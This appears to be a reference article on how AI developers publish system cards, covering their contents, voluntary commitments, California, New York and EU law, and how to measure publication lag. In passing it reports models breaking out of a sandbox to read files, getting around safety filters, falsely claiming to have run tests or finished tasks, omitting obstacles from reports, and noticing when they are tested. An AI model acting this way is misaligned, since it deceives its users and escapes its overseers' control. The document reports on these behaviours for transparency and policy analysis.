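# Differences among AI developers in whether and when they publish system cards

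## What a system card is and why its date matters

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports the safety tests it ran on a system, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Many companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish one when they release a new model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before deployment. A model card is an older and usually shorter document on a model's uses, test results and limits. Some developers use "model card" for what others call a system card, and the word "card" on its own covers both.

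Developers differ in whether they publish a system card, how soon after release it appears, and how much it contains. These differences matter because outsiders cannot repeat much of the testing, some of which developers run on model versions they never release.

### One card, section by section

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for both carries the same date. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, blocks certain work in biology and computer security, while Mythos allows more of that work for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

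One of the longer chapters covers tests of ordinary ability in programming, mathematics, web search, computer use, office and legal work, medicine and biology. Anthropic found that the two new models beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most of these tests. On benchmarks where the model programs on its own, they matched or exceeded Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task. The scores for rival models come mostly from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards, so the comparisons are only as reliable as those sources.

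Developers run dangerous-capability tests to learn whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, or cause one itself. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risk. The policy has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

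Anthropic did much of this testing on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards that make it refuse, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to plan attacks with it and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. On two long automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treats as notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis firms' screening, and it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores predict a working virus.

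Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as having reached CB-1 and that the model fell short of CB-2. One exercise in the card is in slight tension with the CB-2 conclusion. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The best of the generalist teams outscored one of the two specialist teams on every measure, and seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task impossible without the model. The exercise is weak evidence because it had only five teams and the specialists did slightly better overall, but readers can judge that for themselves only because Anthropic published it.

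For cyber risk, Anthropic tested how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, and found it the strongest overall of any model it had released. It also considered two autonomy risks. The first is that a model that people rely on heavily, and that has access to sensitive assets, might secretly act against them. Anthropic accepts that this risk applies to Mythos 5.1 but rates it low. The second is that AI might speed up research, including AI research, enough to upset international security. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress attributable to AI, or a model close to replacing its senior researchers, and it found neither.

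The longest chapter covers whether the model lies, breaks instructions or hides what it is doing. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished tasks. But it more readily followed operators' instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood low in harm. Monitoring of internal use caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A shorter chapter covers the model's welfare and includes interviews in which it describes its own circumstances.

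Outside testing takes up less space, and Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Another partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic reported the incident and rated its severity as low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days later, has separate headings for outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

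Safeguards are measures meant to prevent people from misusing a capable model. For biological risks, they include filters that check exchanges as they happen, limits on who gets an exemption, payments to people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Fable's cyber filters also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic chose a wide margin of safety while it works on their accuracy. The card's paragraph on this may be the most useful one for an ordinary customer.

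System cards also give developers' reasons for releasing a model. For each threshold, Anthropic states whether the model has reached it, which safeguards apply and how much risk remains. In this card it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but still released the model. OpenAI reasons similarly under its Preparedness Framework, whose levels include High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity and was its first publicly released model to meet the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1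 Astra in September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done.

### From the model card to the system card

Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors proposed the model card in 2019. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, a secondary history of the form, describes their proposal as a short standard report on a trained model that states who should use it, for what, how well it performs and where performance varies between groups of people. OpenAI published a card in that spirit in November 2026, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children,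 compared with 85 to 90% for the other racial groups reported. They also explain that firms hold such figures back because publishing them invites criticism and perhaps liability.

Meta introduced its system cards in 2022. It argued that a card for a single model leaves out the many other models, ranking rules and design choices in a product. An early system card explained how Instagram, which Meta owns, orders a user's feed.

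OpenAI extended the term "system card" to large language models with GPT-4 in 2023. More than fifty experts took part in the adversarial testing, Samadi writes, and an outside group, ARC, judged that the model probably could not copy itself and gather resources unaided. OpenAI warned that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. Later cards tied test results to a rule about release. The 2024 GPT-4o card scored the model by category of risk, under a policy of not deploying any model whose risk stayed High after safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 Claude 4 card explained why the larger of two models needed stricter protections than the smaller. OpenAI has since moved its cards to a website where it can revise them. The website makes the cards easier to search, but Samadi points out that it also makes it harder to be sure of preserving what an earlier version claimed.

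Developers have not settled on a name for these documents. Anthropic uses "system card", though not consistently. The change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction from "model card" to "system card", and a few lines later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda and updates, along with a model card for the image classifier. Google DeepMind publishes model cards that, in Samadi's reading, hold much of what others put in a system card. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) counted 22 system cards from Meta, most of them explaining how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show, while Meta's Llama language models came with model cards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses "model card". DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers mostly issue technical reports, which focus on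 training and benchmark scores, together with a descriptive page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face also calls that page a model card, regardless of what it contains on safety. Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that the lack of a common structure will confuse anyone comparing products.

Short documents that rely on longer ones add to the difficulty. In December 2025 OpenAI covered GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* and described its approach to safety as largely the same as in two earlier cards. In October 2026 it covered GPT-6.1 Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum has its own test sections, but readers also need the Astra card for a full account.

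### Who writes and approves a card

The developer writes the system card, chooses most of the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether the model has crossed them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group determined that the company's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini had not reached any High threshold. Anthropic uses results from outside testers in its risk assessment and launch decision, but makes both itself. Outside bodies do not normally audit the finished card. Developers still write the cards themselves, though their choices are limited by their own promises about what to publish and by legal requirements that now apply to some of them.

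Errors can therefore remain until the developer corrects them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A day later, the company removed a quotation from an older model that it had attributed to the new one. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of the group's report.

Judgements in a system card are harder to correct than quotations. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it concluded that using the model internally did not double the company's pace of AI research, so the model stayed below the threshold. thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the point estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which includes the threshold of 2. The objection seems fair on the numbers, though the judgement was still Anthropic's to make. METR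 had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, but for a newer internal model, so its figure is weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2. thezvi also reports that, the day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Why the date matters

A system card published with a model reaches people while they are still deciding how to use the model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the models. thezvi quotes the card's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A firm that gives GPT-6.2 long jobs can therefore check the output from the first day instead of trusting the model's summary. If the card had come out a month later, it would have reached people who had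 already relied on those summaries for a month.

An early card also helps outside testers decide what to investigate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under test more often than any other recent Claude model. A researcher who learns this from a card on launch day can disguise the tests better, or put less trust in good behaviour, without having to discover the problem first. If the card arrives after the researcher has published, it may only confirm what the public already knows. It can still add how often a behaviour occurs across all of the developer's internal use, which only the developer can count.

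A system card's contents can change after the date on its cover. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 card on 6, 10 and 17 February 2026. On the 10th it added links to a sabotage risk report published that day. It also changed its description of an earlier commitment from covering "all future models" above a certain capability to covering "all future frontier models", to match the commitment's original wording.

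Timing also determines how to classify a failure, meaning a specific unwanted behaviour of a named model, such as deceiving a user or acting outside its permissions. A failure is a developer-first disclosure if the model's developer was the first to report it publicly, and an outsider-first disclosure if users, journalists, outside researchers or public bodies were first.

An invented company, Larch, releases a model on 1 March. In February, its staff noticed that the model's output sometimes included false claims that it had run software tests. If Larch publishes a card describing this failure on 1 March, the failure is developer-first. If a programmer posts logs of it online on 8 March and Larch's card comes out on 20 March, the failure is outsider-first, even though Larch knew just as much in February and even if its card gives the better account.

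The definitions depend on who published a failure first, even if someone else noticed it earlier. For example, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its sandbox, and Anthropic reported this in the system card. That failure is developer-first unless the partner had already made it public.

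## What developers promised to publish and what the law requires

A developer that publishes a system card late has broken a rule only if it promised to publish sooner or the law required it to. The largest American developers promised public reports in 2023 and 2024, but none of them committed to a deadline for publishing a model's card. Since 1 January 2026, California has required publication by the time a model is deployed, and New York's matching rule is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, most of the same information goes to regulators. To judge a missing card, a reader needs to know who released the model, when, and how much computing power was used to train it.

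### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, any weaknesses that affect where people should use the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company may leave out dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish.

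The commitments set no deadline for publishing the report. The closest they come is in the introduction, which says that the duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public includes making test results public. A reader could infer that the report is due at launch, but a company that publishes it six weeks later can respond that it kept its promise to publish one.

It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. They apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major model since then needs a report. If it means the time of each release, only a model more powerful than everything on the market needs one, and a cheaper model or a strong model that arrives second does not. The companies also intended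 the commitments to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, so a company could now claim that California's law has ended its promise. That claim looks weak for fairness and bias, which the California law does not cover.

The G7 countries added a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023, with a similar line on reporting capabilities and limitations. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in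 neither group.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits signatories to less in a single model's report than the White House text does. The signatories affirm existing best practices, including public reporting on a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, but that line does not mention test results. A separate paragraph commits them to public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks.

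The Seoul text sets only one deadline, for a company's general safety framework, which sets out the risks it will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The framework was due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the draft as mostly placeholders and dates the fuller version to August 2025, six months late. Gallagher writes as a critic, for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how companies change or break their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai had not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them as signatories without a framework, along with Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation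 Institute in Abu Dhabi.

### The developers' own rules

The frameworks cover testing much more than publishing. METR compares the twelve on nine points, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for halting a release. One point is when the developer runs its evaluations, typically during training and before and after deployment, but none is when it publishes the results.

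Two developers wrote a publication rule into their frameworks. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to release summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of testing, the capability results and its reasons for deciding to deploy. OpenAI's promise applies to "major deployments", which leaves the company to decide which releases are major, and it gives no date for publication. OpenAI may also shorten or redact what it publishes.

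Statements by Google's staff to reporters make its practice clearer. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, a spokesperson said that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". So Google treated the card as something it could publish after the release. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at greater length. Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's organisation asked whether Google had published any. The spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was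 safe to launch.

Anthropic made the most visible change to its rules in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A threshold that triggers an expensive pause gives a developer a reason to report in its system card that its model has stayed below that threshold.

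Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk without binding Anthropic to any particular safeguard at each level. California requires developers to disclose a summary of the assessments they make under their legal frameworks. If Gallagher's description is right, Anthropic could legally cut much of what its system cards contain.

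### California: SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. It is milder than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. The duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) depend on two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

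Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report is short. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of

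- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework,
- the results of those assessments,
- how far outside evaluators took part, and
- the other steps it took to follow the framework.

A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies the law. For the largest companies, SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary card mandatory and sets a deadline for publishing it.

That date can be earlier than the public launch. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Suppose Larch, the invented company from the previous section, passes both thresholds. If it sells access to twenty chosen customers on 1 March and opens the model to everyone on 20 March, its report is due on 1 March. If the twenty customers were given access mainly to test the model, the report is due on 20 March.

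The required disclosures cover much less than a typical system card. They concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A card could therefore comply while omitting a finding that the model tells programmers it has run tests when it has not. Many of the failures counted in this reference are of that ordinary kind.

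The law also leaves much of the judging to developers. Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, provided it describes and justifies each redaction as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years. Outsiders may not know whether the law covers a model, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify this. The department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

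The law requires some reports that the public will not see. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law, though the office will publish anonymised totals from 2027. A developer can therefore report a failure to the state long before describing it in a system card, and the date of the state report does not count as the date of public disclosure.

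Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under this provision. A large developer faces the same penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Gallagher argues that the maximum is too small to deter a company then valued at $730 billion, and that the law lacks strong minimum standards and independent checks. Dean Ball, whose view Gallagher reports, sees the lack of detailed standards as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define good practice. The dispute matters little for comparing publication dates, because the date is the one part of the reporting duty that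 an outsider can usually check without the developer's help.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose nearly the same reporting duty as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same list of required contents, the same rule that the report must appear before or with deployment, and the same provision for system cards. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

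New York's law differs from California's mostly in enforcement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write rules, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with it and pay its costs. The statement covers who owns and runs the company, so it will not substitute for a system card.

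A federal law could still override both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the recommendations did not include a federal requirement to publish a safety framework.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require a public transparency report. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, must keep technical documentation that includes test results. They must give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. They must also give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25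 operations, a tenth of the California figure. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the regulator. The duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's power to fine model providers began in August 2026, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including its risk assessment and safeguards, by the time it puts the model on the market. The company agrees to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Office may therefore hold a full report on a model that has no public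 card, so a missing card is poor evidence that the developer did no testing.

For China, one review in October 2026 did not find binding rules that require developers to publish the results of model safety tests.

### Alleged breaches and the developers' answers

The clearest accusation that a developer broke its voluntary promises concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that the model had been out since late March without a system card, and compared this with the White House, G7 and Seoul texts. They thought the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. Google had advertised it as leading common benchmarks by meaningful margins, which would put it in scope under any definition of the frontier. Google repeated its answer from a week earlier, that it had tested the model before release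 and that a report was coming. Nolan and Kahn also noted that OpenAI had published its card for Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web, weeks after release. British lawmakers later wrote to Google DeepMind about the Gemini release.

Google did not refuse to publish, and the White House commitments set no deadline, so their wording does not support calling the delay a literal breach. It is fair to call it a breach of their spirit, because a report on a "new" release loses much of its purpose if it arrives after people have begun to rely on the model. The introduction to the commitments suggests that the companies understood this.

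The allegation under SB 53 is that OpenAI did not follow its own framework, although it published its card on time. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in the card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods.

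Gallagher notes that OpenAI weakens this answer by also saying that it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued in Fortune that a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan. The Attorney General's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing state law. Gallagher, writing after 20 March 2026, reported no penalty. Much of the evidence in this dispute came from the card itself, so the case was not a failure to publish. If the allegation is correct, the breach was in what OpenAI did before release.

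Google's Deep Think update is closer to a missing report, although Gallagher does not allege that it violated SB 53. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and its model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. If so, and if the model passed California's computing threshold, it seems Google was required to publish a transparency report a week earlier than it did. Google says Deep Think ran on the older model, in which case no new report was due unless the update counted as a substantial modification. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing which model was running.

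The table below compares the duties. The dates in the third column are for reports on individual models, except where an entry mentions a framework.

| Duty | Who must comply | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023: public report on each significant new model within scope | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024: public safety framework, plus reporting on capabilities, limitations and uses | 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu and MiniMax | Framework by February 2025; none for a model's report | None |
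| SB 53, California: basic transparency report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Before or at deployment, since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| SB 53, California: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same developers, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Before or at deployment, since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
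| EU AI Act: test documentation for regulators, public summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation on request; no public safety report required | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice: model report to the AI Office | Companies that signed the safety chapter, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | By the time the model goes on the market | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
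| RAISE Act, New York: the same reports as SB 53 | Developers above the SB 53 thresholds whose models have a link to New York | Before or at deployment, from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |

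## Setting the rules for a comparison

Even with a deadline in state law, anyone comparing developers has to decide what counts as one release, what date to measure from, which documents qualify and which models each document covers. Depending on those choices, the same record can receive a perfect score or a zero.

Alder, a hypothetical developer, releases a public preview of a new model in three sizes on 1 March. On 22 March it publishes a system card that names only the largest. On 1 June it declares all three generally available, meaning that it regards them as finished products. The table shows how this record counts under six sets of rules.

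| Unit | Clock starts at | Does the card cover sizes it does not name? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | General availability | Does not matter | 1 of 1 on time |
| Family | First public access | Does not matter | 0 of 1 on time, 1 is 21 days late |
| Model | General availability | Yes | 3 of 3 on time |
| Model | General availability | No | 1 of 3 on time, 2 have no card |
| Model | First public access | Yes | 0 of 3 on time, 3 are 21 days late |
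| Model | First public access | No | 0 of 3 on time, 1 is 21 days late, 2 have no card |

Alder could accurately cite the first row and a critic the last, but the last is the better main count because it describes what users faced. For three weeks anyone could use all three models without a card, and two of the models never got one. An average lag leaves out those two models because it can include only cards that exist. Alder's average is 21 days in both of the last two rows, so a comparison needs to give both coverage and publication lag.

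### What counts as one release

Many developers publish one card for a set of related models, and counting by family fits that practice. It also avoids making a developer look worse because it sells more sizes of a model. But it gives Alder a perfect score for documenting one model in three, and the compiler has to decide where a family ends. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, for example, could be two families or two members of one.

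A compiler could instead give every dated version its own row. This is the most exact unit, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. It is also the hardest to apply, and it penalises openness, because a developer that numbers every update will appear to document a smaller share of its releases than one that updates quietly.

The best compromise is one row for each model that a developer offers under its own name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, does this in a database of 3,731 models, identifying each by its best-known name. A setting that makes the same model reason for longer does not get a separate row. Two products with different safeguards get a row each, even if they run the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore get separate rows, and their shared card was on time for both.

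The compiler also has to standardize model names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collects test results on 5,816 models, maps labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to one identifier so that one model's results aren't split across several records. In a comparison of cards, the original label is also worth keeping, because "0613" marks a particular dated version, which may not be the one the developer tested.

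Even with a sensible unit, coverage rates depend partly on how many names a company uses for its models. For this reason, the research firm SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by the rates in its census of Chinese releases, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Listing the number of model families beside the number of models lets readers see how much of a gap comes from naming.

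Whatever the unit of comparison, the compiler must start from a list of releases and then look for their cards. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) analysed ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face. That suited a study of what cards contain, but a sample of existing cards cannot show how many models have none.

### When the clock starts

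Developers often release a model in stages, such as access for selected customers, then a public preview and later general availability. Some also publish the weights, the learned numbers that let others run the model on their own machines.

Customers given access before a public release can be real users. The think tank CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos with organisations such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia and later released Fable 5 to the public. Timing system cards from the start of limited access protects such users and is close to California's definition of deployment, but the date can be hard to establish because outsiders may hear of a private arrangement late or never. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes such "trusted-access"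 models from public releases.

General availability is easier to date because developers usually announce it. A preview is also arguably unfinished, so a card written for it may soon be outdated. This issue arises with Google's preview label. But the developer chooses when to drop the label and could leave a widely used model in preview for months. The case for starting the clock early is strongest when a developer publishes weights, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

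This comparison measures the timing of system cards from a model's release, meaning the first date on which people other than the developer and its invited testers can use or download the model. Customers who use the model for their own work count as outside users, even if the developer chose them. Recording the date of each stage lets readers recalculate the results from a different starting point. Anyone alleging a breach of the law should use the law's own definition of release.

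Release dates differ by place and channel. GovAI found that people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app. Developers in both places got access at the same time through the API, the interface for building the model into other software. The simplest rule is to use the earliest release date in any place and through any channel. A comparison should also use one time zone, because an evening launch in California falls on the next day in Beijing.

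Ready-made lists of dates need checking against developers' announcements. Epoch AI's date field may hold the date of publication, announcement or release, and when only the month is known, Epoch enters the 15th. If a model came out on the 1st and its card on the 10th, entering the 15th as the release date would make the card look five days early when it was nine days late. Epoch AI also dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025 in one table, six days after Google announced it. The *AI Frontier Model Tracker*, from the company DemandSphere, listed 42 models in April 2026 and corrected six release dates in a single audit that month.

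### Which documents count

A rule that accepts only documents titled "system card" or "model card" is easy to check, but it would exclude a technical report full of safety results and admit a nearly empty page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face and found a card for 67% of them. The shortest card had 11 characters. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 99.6% of the site's 500 most-downloaded models had a card, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety.

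In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used a loose standard for what to count. They scored 50 models on anything an automated search could find in public, including cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, because they reasoned that regulators and users have to rely on the same scattered material. This method suits a study of how much developers have disclosed by now, but it is much less useful for studying timing because the pieces may have appeared on several dates.

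A better test is whether the developer published the document, it concerns a named model, and it contains at least one result or substantive conclusion from a safety test. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis used a similar standard and did not count general claims that a developer had safety-trained or evaluated a model. Under this rule, an addendum, a technical report, the notes on a download page or a blog post can qualify. The compiler should record the type of each document so that readers who want only formal cards can exclude the rest. A confidential report to the EU's AI Office does not qualify, since outsiders cannot read it.

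Qualifying documents can be hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) described a search for the summaries of training content that the EU requires. The group came across the Google, Anthropic and Mistral pages by chance, and OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act. "No card found" therefore reports only the result of a search, and it needs a list of the places searched and a date.

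The results of a comparison depend on when its search ended. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a ranking of AI companies, used evidence collected up to 8 November 2025 and warned that this left out Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model released two days before the cut-off may still get a card, so recording "no card after 2 days" is fairer than recording "no card".

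### Which models a card covers

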